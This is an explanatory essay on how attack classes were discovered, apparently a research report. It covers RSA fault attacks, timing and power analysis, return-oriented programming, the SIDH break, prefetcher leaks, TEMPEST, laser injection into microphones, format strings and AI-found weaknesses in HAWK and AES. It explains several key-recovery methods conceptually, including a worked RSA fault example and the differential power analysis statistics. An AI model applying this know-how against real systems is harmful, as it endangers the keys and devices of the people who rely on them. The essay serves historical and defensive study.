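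Murali and colleagues point out that someone would have to write a new model by hand to make Revizor look for traces outside the cache. Computers can do part of this modelling. In *Automated Template-free Synthesis of Instruction-Centric Leakage Contracts for Black-Box CPUs* (2026), Moreno Sánchez, Patrignani and colleagues start with an empty contract and use a fuzzer to find a leak that it doesn't cover. Their program then adds a rule for that leak to the contract and searches again. On real Intel-compatible and ARM processors, it learnt rules for well-known leaks. People still chose the side channels to measure and the language for the rules, and that language can describe only leaks that depend on individual instructions and their data.

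A suitable oracle can detect a fault only if the inputs trigger it. The memory industry's old "hammer" test had the right oracle for Rowhammer, but it repeated each write far too few times. Once vulnerable chips existed, a fuzzer that varied the number of repetitions could have found the fault without any theory of charge leakage.

A fuzzer can therefore find an attack that nobody has thought of, but someone must first decide what should never happen, where to look for signs of it and what to vary. Fuzzers have had little chance to find a new class of processor attack, because nearly all of the relevant fuzzers appeared after people had learned from Spectre and Meltdown where to look. Their record since 2018 is thus weak evidence that they can't find one.

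Somebody also has to recognise an unusual result as important. The 1990 fuzz study found a crash of the kind that attackers later exploited in format-string attacks, but nobody treated it as a new attack class at the time. Oleksenko and colleagues saw unexplained violations on a Zen 1 processor in their 2025 tests, but stopped investigating them when AMD could not reproduce the result on an equivalent chip. An AI agent that can design and run its own follow-up experiments could investigate many more such anomalies than a small research team has time for.

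## Which attack classes were worked out before anyone measured them?

People worked out some attacks from a formula, a manual or a design paper before testing them on a real system, and some hardly needed the test. These attacks are the best evidence that ideas alone can be enough to discover an attack. Rowhammer, by contrast, began with failing computers, and several recent processor leaks began with a fuzzer's report that nobody could explain at first.

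### One wrong signature

Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton announced in *On the Importance of Checking Computations* (1996) that a computer can reveal its secret key if it makes a single mistake while signing a message. Their best-known result concerns RSA, a widely used system for encryption and digital signatures.

The owner of an RSA key picks two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes their product N and a number e. The owner also keeps a secret number d, chosen so that raising a number to the power d and then to the power e, modulo N, gives back the original number. To sign a message m, the owner computes S = m^d mod N. Anyone can check the signature by confirming that S^e mod N equals m. The key is safe only if nobody can work out p and q from N.

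Most implementations save time by calculating the signature once modulo p and once modulo q, then combining the two results using the Chinese remainder theorem. The numbers are half as long, so each calculation needs half as many multiplications, and each multiplication takes a quarter of the time. Together, the two calculations take a quarter of the time of the direct one.

Suppose an error spoils the half modulo p but leaves the half modulo q intact. The faulty signature F then satisfies

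F^e ≡ m (mod q), but F^e ≢ m (mod p).

The difference F^e − m is therefore a multiple of q but not of p, which means that

gcd(F^e − m, N) = q.

Computers can quickly find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, even if the numbers have hundreds of digits. Dividing N by q then gives p, and the attacker can calculate d.

In a small example, p = 13, q = 11, N = 143, e = 7 and m = 2. The correct signature is 63, which is 8 mod 11 and 11 mod 13. If an error changes the value mod 13 to 5, the computer outputs 96. The attacker computes 96^7 mod 143 = 112, whereas a correct signature would have given 2. The difference is 110, and gcd(110, 143) = 11, which is q.

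Arjen Lenstra found this version, which needs only the message and one faulty signature, while the original attack also needed the correct signature. *On the Importance of Checking Cryptographic Protocols for Faults* (1997), the conference version of the work, cites Lenstra's memo of 28 September 1996. In the example, 96 − 63 = 33, and gcd(33, 143) is again 11.

The derivation doesn't depend on what caused the error or how large it was, as long as it affected only one half. Unlike Rowhammer, the attack therefore required no measurements. *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations* (Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, 2001) also describes an attack on RSA without the shortcut, but it relies on the assumption that the error flips a single bit at a random step, and it needs about 1,000 faulty signatures for a key of typical length. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton had started with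 this weaker result.

Jean-Jacques Quisquater and Chantal Couvreur had published the shortcut in 1982, about 14 years before the attack was discovered. An American government standard had also already suggested that hardware faults might compromise a cryptographic device. The missing idea was to work out what a wrong answer reveals, so the discovery of this attack was clearly limited by insight.

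Nobody had yet shown that an attacker could cause such errors on purpose. In August 2000, Boneh and colleagues still called their attacks "currently theoretical" and knew of no published experiments. They expected the sensors in most smartcards to make useful faults cost more than an attacker could gain. *Optical Fault Induction Attacks* (Skorobogatov and Anderson, 2002) reported using a second-hand $30 flashgun to set or reset any chosen bit in a microcontroller's memory, and said the method might also cause errors in cryptographic calculations. *Fault Attacks on RSA with CRT* (Aumüller, Bier and colleagues, 2003) reported results from attacks on RSA itself, using smartcards whose hardware protections the researchers had switched off.

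Confirmation took about six years. The mathematics was correct, but the guess about cost was too optimistic, at least for ordinary microcontrollers. An attacker may not have to cause the error. *Beware of RSA Fault Attacks* (2022) describes work by Sullivan and colleagues, who recovered private keys from faulty signatures that real systems had produced.

### Keys from running time

Paul Kocher's timing attack, also from 1996, works because software takes slightly longer to multiply some numbers than others. A simple RSA program works through the bits of the private exponent d one at a time and does an extra multiplication whenever the bit is 1. An attacker who knows the program and the messages can calculate how long that multiplication should take for each message.

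Suppose the attacker has measured the total time for many messages. If the calculation has w steps whose times vary independently with variance σ², and the measurement noise has variance ν², the totals vary by

ν² + wσ².

The attacker guesses a bit, predicts how long the resulting step would take for each message, and subtracts that from the message's total time. If the guess is correct, the variance across messages falls to ν² + (w − 1)σ², but if it is wrong, the subtracted times are unrelated to what the computer did and the variance rises to ν² + (w + 1)σ². The attacker keeps the guess that gives the lower variance and moves on to the next bit.

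Kocher did time a common cryptographic library on a PC to check that the differences were large enough. But people had been able to time programs throughout the nearly two decades that RSA had existed. The attack was limited by insight because cryptographers had treated RSA as a mathematical function and seldom asked what else its implementation revealed. *Timing Leaks Everything* (2018) points to one forerunner, a 1993 paper in which Jeff Naughton and Lipton, who later co-discovered the fault attack, used timing to uncover hash functions.

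Establishing how dangerous the attack was in practice took longer. The timeline in *SQUIP and Why We Need To Study Processors Like Nature* (Gast and Gruss, 2023) lists "Runtime could leak crypto keys" for 1996 and "Runtime does leak crypto keys" for 2004, though David Brumley and Dan Boneh had already extracted a key from a web server over a local network in 2003. Until then, many people had assumed that network noise would hide such small timing differences. Only a test could show whether it did, even though reasoning had already shown that the information was there.

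### Return-oriented programming

In 2007, Hovav Shacham showed how an attacker can perform arbitrary computations on a victim's computer without adding any code to it. Attackers had traditionally written their own instructions into memory and made a vulnerable program jump to them. Makers of processors and operating systems responded by letting a program write to a region of memory or run code from it, but not both. Attackers could still jump to whole functions already in memory, a technique that a programmer known as Solar Designer had published in 1997. Most people thought this gave attackers much less freedom than running their own code.

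Shacham used smaller pieces of code, each a few instructions ending in a return. A return instruction makes the processor continue at an address stored on the stack, a region of memory for temporary data, so someone who controls the stack can make the processor run these pieces one after another. Shacham argued that any large enough collection of code for x86 processors, the type in most PCs, contains enough of them to perform any computation. This is because x86 instructions vary in length. If the processor starts reading in the middle of one, it reads a different instruction, so the code contains many sequences that no programmer wrote.

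He checked the claim by searching the standard library of a Linux system. This was a kind of observation, but anyone could read the file, and Intel had fully documented the processor's instruction set. The lag was ten years measured from 1997, but closer to three measured from when the defence became common on PCs. Before then, attackers had little reason to look for a way around it.

The principle also worked on other processors. In 2008, Shacham and others extended it to SPARC, whose instructions all have the same length, so the variable-length instructions in the x86 argument were helpful but not necessary. In 2009, another team used it to take over a voting machine whose hardware prevented code in ordinary memory from running.

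### A theorem from 1997

The attack on SIDH needed no physical measurement. David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed SIDH in 2011 as a way of agreeing on a secret key that even a quantum computer could not discover. NIST, the American standards agency, was still considering a version called SIKE when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published their attack in July 2022.

SIDH uses elliptic curves, whose points can be added to one another, and isogenies, which are maps between curves that preserve this addition. Each user starts from the same public curve, follows a secret sequence of isogenies to another curve, and publishes that curve. Finding the sequence from the two curves alone seems to be very hard. To agree on a key, however, the users must also publish where their secret isogenies send certain points of the starting curve.

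Those extra points made it possible to recover the secret. An isogeny from a surface made by combining two elliptic curves usually leads to a surface that does not split into two curves again. In 1997, the mathematician Ernst Kani proved exactly when it does. Castryck and Decru realised that they could use this result to check guesses about the secret route one step at a time. For each guess, they use the published points to construct an isogeny from a suitable pair of curves. The resulting surface splits if the guess is right and almost certainly doesn't if it is wrong.

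Their program broke the smallest standard version of SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core, and the largest in less than a day. Anyone could check the result by running the program and looking at the recovered key.

The eleven-year lag came despite public scrutiny of the scheme. SIKE had been in NIST's public competition since 2017, and Microsoft had offered $50,000 for breaking a reduced version. Specialists already suspected the extra points, which the attack later used. In 2017, Christophe Petit showed that these points weakened some variants of SIDH, though not the version people intended to use. Jao told Ars Technica that the attack required no new mathematics and that somebody could have noticed it at any time. Few people knew both this kind of cryptography and the theory of such surfaces well enough to connect them.

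This is arguably a small attack class rather than the failure of one design, and its discovery was limited purely by insight. Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale published a related attack in August 2022 and pointed out that it threatened any scheme that reveals the same kind of points. It did not affect isogeny schemes that keep those points hidden.

### Predictions from design papers

Processor designers publish many ideas before anyone builds them. For *Opening Pandora's Box* (2021), Sanchez Vicarte, Shome and colleagues read this literature to find out which proposals would leak secrets. They identified seven kinds of optimisation that would reveal data people had considered safe, or reveal data in a new way. All seven would undermine the standard defence against timing attacks, constant-time programming, in which secrets never affect which instructions run, which addresses they access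 or how long they take.

| Optimisation | What an attacker could learn | Evidence in commercial processors |
|---|---|---|
| Computation simplification | Whether an input has a special value, such as zero | Limited forms attacked before 2021 |
| Pipeline compression | Whether a number is small | Limited forms attacked before 2021 |
| Silent stores | Whether a new value equals the one it replaces | Limited form reported before 2021 |
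| Computation reuse | Whether a calculation repeats earlier inputs | None apparent |
| Value prediction | Whether a result matches the processor's guess | Found in Apple chips |
| Register-file compression | Whether registers hold certain values | None apparent |
| Data memory-dependent prefetching | The contents of memory | Found in Apple, Intel and Arm chips |

The last of these produced the most alarming prediction. An ordinary prefetcher uses the addresses a program has accessed to fetch data the program is likely to need next. A data memory-dependent prefetcher also uses the data itself. If a program keeps using one table's entries to look up positions in a second table, the prefetcher does the same lookups in advance.

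Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues analysed a published prefetcher design that could follow three tables in a row. The prefetcher has no information about where a table ends, so it can run past the end of the first one and read a number that an attacker has placed there. It uses that number as a position in the second table, far beyond the table's real end, and reads a secret. It then uses the secret as a position in the third table, which leaves a trace in the cache. The attacker could read almost any memory this way, without transient execution. A version that followed only two tables would expose only data close to the first table.

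They had no processor with this prefetcher, so they checked each step against the published design. They also confirmed that eBPF, the Linux feature Horn had used for Spectre, would accept the kind of program the attack needs. For silent stores, where the processor skips a write that wouldn't change the stored value, they built a simulated processor and used it to attack a constant-time encryption program. They calculated that an attacker would need at most 524,288 attempts to recover the key. A single skipped write changed the running time by more than 100 cycles, but only after they added instructions to the victim's program to amplify the difference.

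### From prediction to Apple's chips

Some of the same researchers then looked for a real prefetcher of this kind. They turned to Apple's M1 and A14 chips after AnandTech reported signs of "memory magic" in Apple's designs, according to the website for their attack, Augury. In 2022, Sanchez Vicarte, Flanders and colleagues reported in *Augury* that the chips contained such a prefetcher. Once a program had followed three addresses in a list, the prefetcher began fetching later addresses in the list and the data they pointed to, so it could leak data the program had never read.

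The prediction was right about the kind of leak but not about its details. Apple's prefetcher searched memory for addresses, whereas the 2021 attack relied on numbered positions in tables. Augury could leak only addresses. The researchers had no complete attack, and they wrote on their website that the problem was "right now not that bad."

GoFetch (2024) showed that the prefetcher activates under much broader conditions than Augury described. It examines any value loaded from memory and may treat it as an address. The attackers choose inputs so that a value resembling an address appears in the victim's calculation only if they have guessed part of the key correctly. They then use cache timing to check whether the prefetcher accessed that address. They extracted keys from constant-time implementations of four cryptographic systems, including two designed to withstand quantum computers.

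Even then, researchers did not fully understand the prefetcher. Sprengers, Bognar and colleagues (2026) point out in *SecDMP* that GoFetch reported behaviour its own model could not explain. When a program looped through an array of random values, Apple's chip followed addresses stored after the array. Sprengers and colleagues suspect that a second, ordinary prefetcher loaded those addresses first.

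Value prediction has a similar history. A processor that uses it guesses what a read from memory will return and carries on with the guess. Architects had proposed it by 1996, and in *FLOP*, Kim, Chuang and colleagues found it in Apple's M3, M4 and A17 Pro chips by reading memory at shuffled addresses. On the M3's fast cores, 500 reads of identical values took about half as many cycles as 500 reads of random values. On the M2, the values made no difference.

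The 2021 analysis focused on whether an attacker could tell the processor's right guesses from its wrong ones. FLOP instead made the processor compute with a wrong guess, much as in Spectre, and read private emails and location history through the Safari browser. The real weakness was more dangerous than the one in the analysis. FLOP confirms the earlier prediction but isn't presented as a test of it, so the prediction may not have led to the discovery.

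Silent stores are a weaker case, because Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues already cited evidence of a limited form in Intel processors. In a June 2021 post, *Your CPU May Have Slowed Down on Wednesday* (copied on Hacklines), the programmer Travis Downs reported that an Intel update had just switched off an optimisation for writing zeros because of a security flaw, though he was not completely sure that the update explained what he saw. The flaw's catalogue number dates from 2020, so Intel probably knew of it before Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues published their paper.

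Three of the optimisations were already known in some form. The other four were predictions, and two have come true. The remaining two, computation reuse and register-file compression, are unconfirmed, though a manufacturer could be using either without saying so. This is a good record, but the researchers had reason to expect at least one success because Intel had already patented the three-table prefetcher.

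### Filling the gaps in a table

Canella and colleagues also used their tree of transient execution attacks to make predictions. For Meltdown, they listed the events that make a processor stop an instruction and asked whether each one might let later instructions briefly use data they shouldn't have.

Two of the untested events produced leaks. On Intel processors, an attacker could read memory that a program had locked with protection keys, which programs use to quickly restrict access to parts of their own memory. On both Intel and AMD processors, an attacker could get around a hardware check that a position lies within a list. The second leak was the first Meltdown-type attack demonstrated on AMD processors, which many people had thought immune.

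Six other ideas failed on the processors the researchers tried. They found no leak from dividing by zero, from misaligned data, from exceeding the limits of a memory segment, or from the kernel accessing a program's memory where a protection forbids it. They also could not make a processor briefly run code from memory marked as non-executable, or continue after an invalid instruction. They suspect that processors check for some of these errors so early that the forbidden data never becomes available. They could not have learned which errors those were from the public description.

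"A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses" classifies Spectre attacks by how the attacker trains a branch predictor. The attacker can use the victim's own branch or another branch that shares its prediction, and can do so from inside the victim's program or from a separate one, which gives four combinations. For the predictor that decides whether a branch will happen, researchers had previously used only one combination. The other three were new, and all four worked on the Intel, AMD and ARM processors tested. A fourth new method used the victim's own branch to mislead the predictor of branch destinations. Training that predictor through a different branch failed on AMD and ARM, possibly because the researchers didn't know which address bits those processors use.

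Canella and colleagues warned that their failed experiments did not prove the leaks were impossible, and they were right about division. In their test, dividing by zero on AMD's processors returned only a zero. Divider State Sampling, found in 2023, showed that a division by zero could leak data on processors of the same generation. The table had suggested a good place to look, but the first experiment there missed the leak, as Fogh's had with Meltdown.

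### How complete the description has to be

All these discoveries started from a written description precise enough to reason about, but some descriptions left out much more than others. The formulas for RSA and SIDH contain everything that matters to the attack, so a correct derivation is enough to show that it works. Intel's manuals specify what every x86 instruction does, and Shacham only had to check that a typical library contained the right fragments. A design paper describes how an optimisation would work, but not whether Apple has built it. A list of processor errors leaves out the order in which the hardware checks for them, and only two of the eight new Meltdown ideas worked at first.

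The Meltdown figure is valuable because it includes the failures, which are missing from the record in cryptography. The successes in cryptography still show that a complete description doesn't guarantee an attack will be found quickly. RSA's shortcut was public for 14 years and SIDH for 11 before anyone published these attacks.

In 2026, Sprengers and colleagues built several prefetchers on an open processor design, showed how they leak, and proved mathematically that their proposed defence adds no leakage beyond that of a processor without the prefetcher. For Intel's prefetcher, however, they had to rely on others' measurements. They presume that it also examines data from discarded reads, because telling those reads apart would need complicated hardware, but nobody outside Intel has established whether it does.

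## Which attack classes began with an accident or a new instrument?

Some attacks depend on signals that don't appear in any formula, manual or design paper. A cipher machine's specification gives the output for each input, but not the radio waves the machine emits or the current it draws. If any attacks could be discovered only after a chance observation, these are the most likely ones.

### A spike on an oscilloscope

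During the Second World War, the American army and navy protected their main teleprinter links with one-time tapes. A mixing machine combined each character of a message with a key character from a tape, and the operators used each tape only once. If the key is random, nobody can work out the message from the encrypted text, no matter how clever they are or how much computing power they have.

*TEMPEST*, a declassified NSA history, describes how Bell Telephone found a way around this cipher in 1943. While Bell was testing one of the mixing machines, a researcher noticed by accident that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory showed a spike each time the machine advanced. He examined the spikes more closely and found he could read the message from them.

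Bell told the Signal Corps, the army's communications branch, about the signals. Its officers doubted that anyone could exploit such small signals in the field and asked for proof. Bell's engineers moved into a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet from a Signal Corps cipher centre, and recorded signals for about an hour. Three or four hours later, they had recovered about 75 per cent of the text.

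Bell then built a modified mixer but had to enclose almost the whole machine, which trapped heat and made maintenance very hard. The Signal Corps rejected it and told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across instead. After the war most of the people involved went home, the files disappeared, and the problem was apparently forgotten. In 1951 the CIA found the same leak in the same model of mixer and read messages from a quarter of a mile down the signal line.

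This time the government examined its other cipher machines, and every one it tested gave off signals. The tests also revealed kinds of leak that Bell had not reported. In rotor machines, the voltage on the power line changed with the number of rotors moving. Some machines leaked their messages through sound, and ordinary soundproofing made eavesdropping easier because it removed the echoes.

Physicists had known since the nineteenth century that changing currents produce radio waves, so an engineer could have suspected the leak without seeing the spike. It would have been much harder to calculate whether the signals differed enough between characters, and carried far enough, for an enemy to read them. The Signal Corps officers tried to judge this without a test and got it wrong. The discovery was therefore limited by experimentation, at least in the sense that Bell could not have convinced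 anyone without the recordings from Varick Street. But the experiment was easy, and two organisations accidentally found the leak in the same machine within eight years of each other.

In 1954 the Soviet Union published limits on radio interference that were much stricter for teleprinters than for industrial motors, although teleprinters caused less interference. A careful reader could have concluded that teleprinters gave off something worth hiding, much as the Graz team later inferred Meltdown from the effort large companies were putting into a minor defence.

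### What a chip's current revealed

Paul Kocher discovered power analysis after he published his timing attack. Some clients of his small consulting firm wanted him to evaluate smartcards. He told Yost (2023), in *Oral History Interview with Paul Kocher*, that he didn't have the equipment to open the chips and probe them, so he bought the cheapest oscilloscope in a local electronics shop. Its screen was so dim that he could read it only in the dark, but he used it to see that the cards' power consumption revealed information about their secrets.

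Kocher knew something about electronics and low-level programming, so he thought cipher designers were wrong to assume that a chip would do its calculations inside a sealed box. He bought an instrument to check this suspicion, so his discovery was not an accident like the one at Bell.

*Differential Power Analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, 1999) shows current measurements from a smartcard running DES, then a widely used cipher. All 16 rounds are visible. A closer view shows the card rotating its key registers once in the second round and twice in the third. In single clock cycles, the current differs depending on whether the program jumps to another instruction or continues to the next one. If a program's jumps depend on its key, an attacker can read parts of the key directly from measurements like these.

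Weaker signals require statistics. The attacker records the current during m encryptions, along with the encrypted results, and guesses six bits of the key. The guess is enough to calculate one bit, b, that the chip must have handled near the end of each encryption. The attacker sorts the recordings by the calculated value of b and, for each moment t, subtracts one group's average from the other's:

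Δ(t) = average current at t when b = 1 − average current at t when b = 0.

If the guess is wrong, the calculated b is right only about half the time. The two groups are then effectively random, and Δ(t) shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/√m. If the guess is right, Δ(t) approaches the bit's real effect on the current, and spikes appear when the chip handles that bit. In one test with 10,000 recordings, the effect was about 40 microamps, which was several times smaller than the ordinary variation at that point but more than ten times larger than the Δ(t) that remained at times when the bit played no part.

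A DES key has 56 bits, so trying every key could take 2⁵⁶ attempts. Power analysis finds 48 of the bits in eight groups of six, which takes at most 8 × 64 = 512 guesses. The attacker can then try all 256 possibilities for the remaining eight bits.

An engineer could have derived this method on paper, because it follows from how transistors work that a chip's current depends slightly on the data it handles. Only measurements could show how large the effect was, and therefore whether an attack needed a few recordings or many millions. An improved version of the attack needed fewer than 15 recordings for most smartcards.

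However, almost any smartcard would have revealed the vulnerability. Kocher (1998) announced that his firm had tested many of them and found them all vulnerable. By 1999, equipment that could take the measurements and send them to a PC cost less than $400. Very few people had a reason to look, because the people who designed ciphers, wrote software and built chips seldom studied one another's work. Kocher gave this explanation 25 years later, but it deserves some trust because the 1999 paper opens with the same point.

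Even with the instrument, reviewers could miss vulnerabilities. Kocher and colleagues mention that several vulnerable products had passed security reviews because the reviewers processed the data naively.

The American government had seen messages leak from rotor machines through power lines more than forty years earlier, but kept its research secret. Although smartcards are very different from rotor machines, a published account might have led somebody to check a chip's power supply much sooner.

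### A microphone that responds to light

Light Commands, an attack made public in November 2019, uses a laser to give orders to voice assistants. *Hackers Can Use Lasers to ‘Speak’ to Your Amazon Echo* (l33tdawg, 2019) reposts Wired's account of the attack's origin. In the spring of 2018, Takeshi Sugawara was visiting Kevin Fu's laboratory at the University of Michigan and wanted to show Fu a strange trick he had discovered. Sugawara pointed a laser at his iPad's microphone and varied the laser's brightness about 1,000 times a second. Fu, listening through earbuds, heard a high-pitched tone.

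In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) varied a laser's brightness to match the sound wave of a spoken command, and a microphone hit by the beam responded as if somebody had said it. Five milliwatts, the power of a laser pointer, was enough to control many smart speakers, while phones and tablets needed about 60 milliwatts. The attack worked at up to 110 metres, the longest distance the researchers could test safely, and at similar distances through closed windows. Earlier attacks with inaudible sound had reached less than 8 metres. Many devices did not check who was speaking, so an attacker could unlock a front door or start a car.

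A microphone's specification covers sound but not light. Yet according to IEEE's *Photoacoustic effects*, Alexander Graham Bell reported in 1880 that sunlight of varying brightness could produce audible sound when it fell on a solid. By 2018, security researchers had also spent years feeding sensors the wrong kind of signal, such as ultrasound to disable motion sensors in drones and light to fool the sensors that count drops in medical infusion pumps. Anyone who had made a table of sensors and signals, as Canella and colleagues did for processor faults, would have found the entry for microphones and light empty, and could have tested that combination with little more than a phone and a laser.

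The attack was also discovered within a few years of becoming useful. Until voice assistants that control locks and cars became common in the 2010s, making a microphone respond to light would have been of little use to an attacker. In the few years after that, discovery was limited by whether somebody thought of the test or happened to try it.

The physical explanation took longer. In *Why Lasers Inject Perceived Sound Into MEMS Microphones*, Cyr, Sugawara and Fu admit that the original work offered "only passing conjectures" about it. *How Lasers Exploit Photoacoustic and Photoelectric Phenomena to Inject Signals* (Cyr, Sumaria and colleagues, 2025) used several colours of laser and a vacuum chamber to separate the possible causes in eight commercial microphones. Some of the signal came from heating, as Bell's work might suggest, but infrared lasers worked by generating electric current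 in the chip that reads the microphone's membrane.

Bell's observation alone would have given an incomplete explanation but a good reason to try the experiment. As with Rowhammer, an attacker didn't need to know the cause.

### A crash that nobody followed up

A correct explanation of the format-string bug was in print for about ten years before anyone publicly recognised the bug as a way to break into computers.

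The fuzz study, *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989), began by accident. One of the researchers had connected to his workstation over a telephone line during a storm, and noise on the line kept adding characters to what he typed. He was surprised that these characters crashed basic programs. The researchers then fed random characters to 88 standard programs on seven versions of Unix. On each system they tested fully, between about a quarter and a third of the programs crashed or froze.

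One random string crashed the C shell, a program that runs a user's commands. The shell read the string as a request to repeat an earlier command, found no such command, and passed an error message containing the string to printf, C's standard printing function. Printf treats a percent sign as the start of a placeholder to be filled with a value. The string contained a percent sign, so printf looked for a value that the shell had not supplied.

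Miller and colleagues understood what had happened. They wrote a second string that asked for a number 888,888,888 characters wide, which made most versions of the shell print spaces seemingly without end. They gave the right remedy, a simpler printing function that ignores placeholders. Elsewhere in the report, they warned that programs that accept more input than they have room for may be security holes, as the Internet worm of 1988 had shown. They called the C shell bug perhaps one of their most interesting, but discussed it only as a reliability problem.

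The csh bug was public before the study appeared in a journal. Cousins (1989) described it in a June 1989 Usenet post, *A tiny bug in Csh which could be quite painful*, and credited the Wisconsin researchers. He explained that printf could interpret the text as a format, suggested trying other placeholders, and asked for comments.

One printf placeholder prints nothing and instead stores the number of characters printed so far at a memory address that the program is supposed to supply. Cowan, Barringer and colleagues explain in *FormatGuard* (2001) that an attacker who controls the format string can use this to change data nearly anywhere in the program's memory, and so take over the program. The placeholder is part of the C standard adopted at the end of 1989, so some of the machines Cousins tried may not have had it yet, but that accounts for little of the delay.

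The flaw soon appeared in important software. CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability reports, found that wu-ftpd, a program for sharing files over the internet, had apparently contained one since 1993. Tymm Twillman was the first person known to have recognised such a hole, which he found while reading the source code of a similar program, ProFTPD. Twillman (1999), in *proftpd 1.2.0pre6 patch*, published a fix on 17 September 1999 and held back his exploit to give people time to install the fix.

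Even then, most people did not take notice until June 2000, when exploits for wu-ftpd and other common programs began to appear. Cowan and colleagues write of a "sudden realization" that the practice was unsafe. About a year later, researchers had found dozens of these holes, which Cowan and colleagues considered the most common way to break into computers remotely. Programmers could find the holes without a new instrument, by searching their code for calls to printf that used other people's text as the format.

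This is among the clearest examples of a discovery limited by insight. Miller and colleagues had already sorted their crashes into eight known causes, and someone looking for new attacks could have considered all eight in an afternoon. This weakens the objection that a single crash stands out from thousands of forgotten bug reports only in hindsight.

People had ignored crashes before. McVoy (2022) quotes Doug McIlroy, an early Unix developer, who remembers Dennis Ritchie feeding a 2,000-character line to every standard program on a system. Many crashed, but nobody was surprised or felt the need to fix them. Programmers had assumed that real input never looked like that, a poor assumption when an attacker chooses the input.

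### Do discoveries in science follow the same pattern?

In a 2012 essay, Freeman Dyson discussed whether science is driven more by ideas, which Kuhn emphasized, or by tools, which Galison emphasized. Alexander Krauss, a researcher at the London School of Economics, has since counted major discoveries that followed new methods or instruments and concluded that tools matter more. He may be right about natural science, but there are several reasons to doubt that such counts apply to attack classes.

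A discovery can use an instrument without having been delayed by the lack of it. Power analysis would count as a discovery made with an oscilloscope, but Bell's laboratory already had oscilloscopes in 1943. The statistical version also needed a way to store and process thousands of recordings, which became cheap much later, so tooling explains part of the delay, but not why so few people had looked at a smartcard's current at all.

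Lists of major discoveries also leave out observations that nobody used. Such a list would not include the C shell crash in 1989, and a count of its entries would not show the ten years in which the idea was missing.

Biology and computer security also differ in the systems they study. Kocher, who had planned to become a vet, told GCN (2008) that much security research resembles the study of living things because both involve applying a stimulus and watching the response. He added that the comparison eventually fails because living systems are vastly more complicated than computers. Biologists often need a new instrument because nobody has a complete description of how a cell works. By contrast, the C shell's developers had its complete source code, and the printf manual explained what a percent sign does.

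Discovering electromagnetic leaks or the effect of light on a microphone is closer to natural science, because nobody designed these effects and no manual describes them. Krauss's argument for tools is more persuasive for attacks of this kind, but the equipment that revealed them was ordinary even at the time. Rowhammer is a better example of a discovery that followed a new instrument, although an ordinary laptop could have shown the effect.

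## What has AI discovered where computation is the only experiment needed?

Cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers, requires no physical measurements, because the full description of a modern cipher is public and a computer can run any experiment on it. An AI system doing cryptanalysis can still fail because it lacks the right idea, or because the computation needed to test the idea is too large.

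Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview found. The model had already found many bugs in cryptographic software, where programmers had implemented a sound algorithm incorrectly. The new attacks exploit weaknesses in the algorithms themselves. Each cost roughly $100,000 to develop, and neither threatens a system in use.

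### A hidden symmetry in HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. According to The Hacker News, it was one of nine candidates that NIST advanced to the third round of a competition in May 2026. Its security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The secret key is a set of vectors that generate the grid, and the public key gives their lengths and the angles between them. To recover the secret key, an attacker has to find very short vectors in the grid, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

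In May 2025, van Gent and Pulles showed in *HAWK* that an attacker who knew an extra symmetry of the grid could roughly halve the number of dimensions. They had no such symmetry and wrote that their work did not affect HAWK's security. Claude found a way to compute such a symmetry from the public key.

HAWK's arithmetic uses a complex number ζ that equals 1 when raised to some power. Replacing ζ with −ζ turns a + bζ + cζ² + dζ³ into a − bζ + cζ² − dζ³ and preserves sums and products. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, call this replacement τ. The earlier attacks they knew of on the problem behind HAWK used only complex conjugation, a different replacement.

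The secret key B is a 2 × 2 matrix of such numbers. The attack looks for the matrix

V = B⁻¹ τ(B).

The attacker doesn't know B, but can write down equations that V must satisfy. Applying τ twice changes nothing, so τ(V) = τ(B)⁻¹B = V⁻¹. Because B has determinant 1, V does too, and inverting it only swaps two entries and changes the signs of the others. This makes τ(V) = V⁻¹ a linear equation, which is easy to solve. A second linear equation connects V to the public key. The solutions to both form a new grid with half as many dimensions as the original, and V is one of its shortest vectors. Once the attacker has V, they can use van Gent and Pulles's method to get a working key.

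By a standard estimate, finding a shortest vector in β dimensions takes about 2^(0.292β) steps. For HAWK-256, the attack reduces β from 211 to 129, which cuts the number of steps from 2⁶² to 2³⁸. Anthropic's post gives the original number as 2⁶⁴. By either figure, the attack reduces the number of steps by a factor of more than 16 million. Straznickas and Weis recovered the secret keys for two HAWK-256 public keys. Recovering each key takes a few hours on one server.

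The designers created HAWK-256 only as a challenge for codebreakers. For the two sizes meant for real use, the estimated number of operations needed for an attack fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸², which is still far too many to carry out. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and the designers withdrew the scheme from the competition.

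Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours. Several copies of Claude read the literature, ran experiments and exchanged messages. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible before another worked out how to use it. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. They mostly gave advice, such as how to keep track of ideas.

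### One guess fewer against AES

AES is the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Its 128-bit version scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers attack variants with fewer rounds to see how large the safety margin is. Claude improved a 2013 attack on seven rounds.

In the 2013 attack, the attacker guesses parts of the key used in the outer rounds, which exposes the four middle rounds, and then looks up their behaviour in an enormous table prepared in advance. A match suggests that the guesses are right. For each candidate pair of messages, the attacker has to try 2²⁴ combinations of guesses. Claude made it unnecessary to guess one byte of the key, which cuts the number of combinations by a factor of 256, to 2¹⁶.

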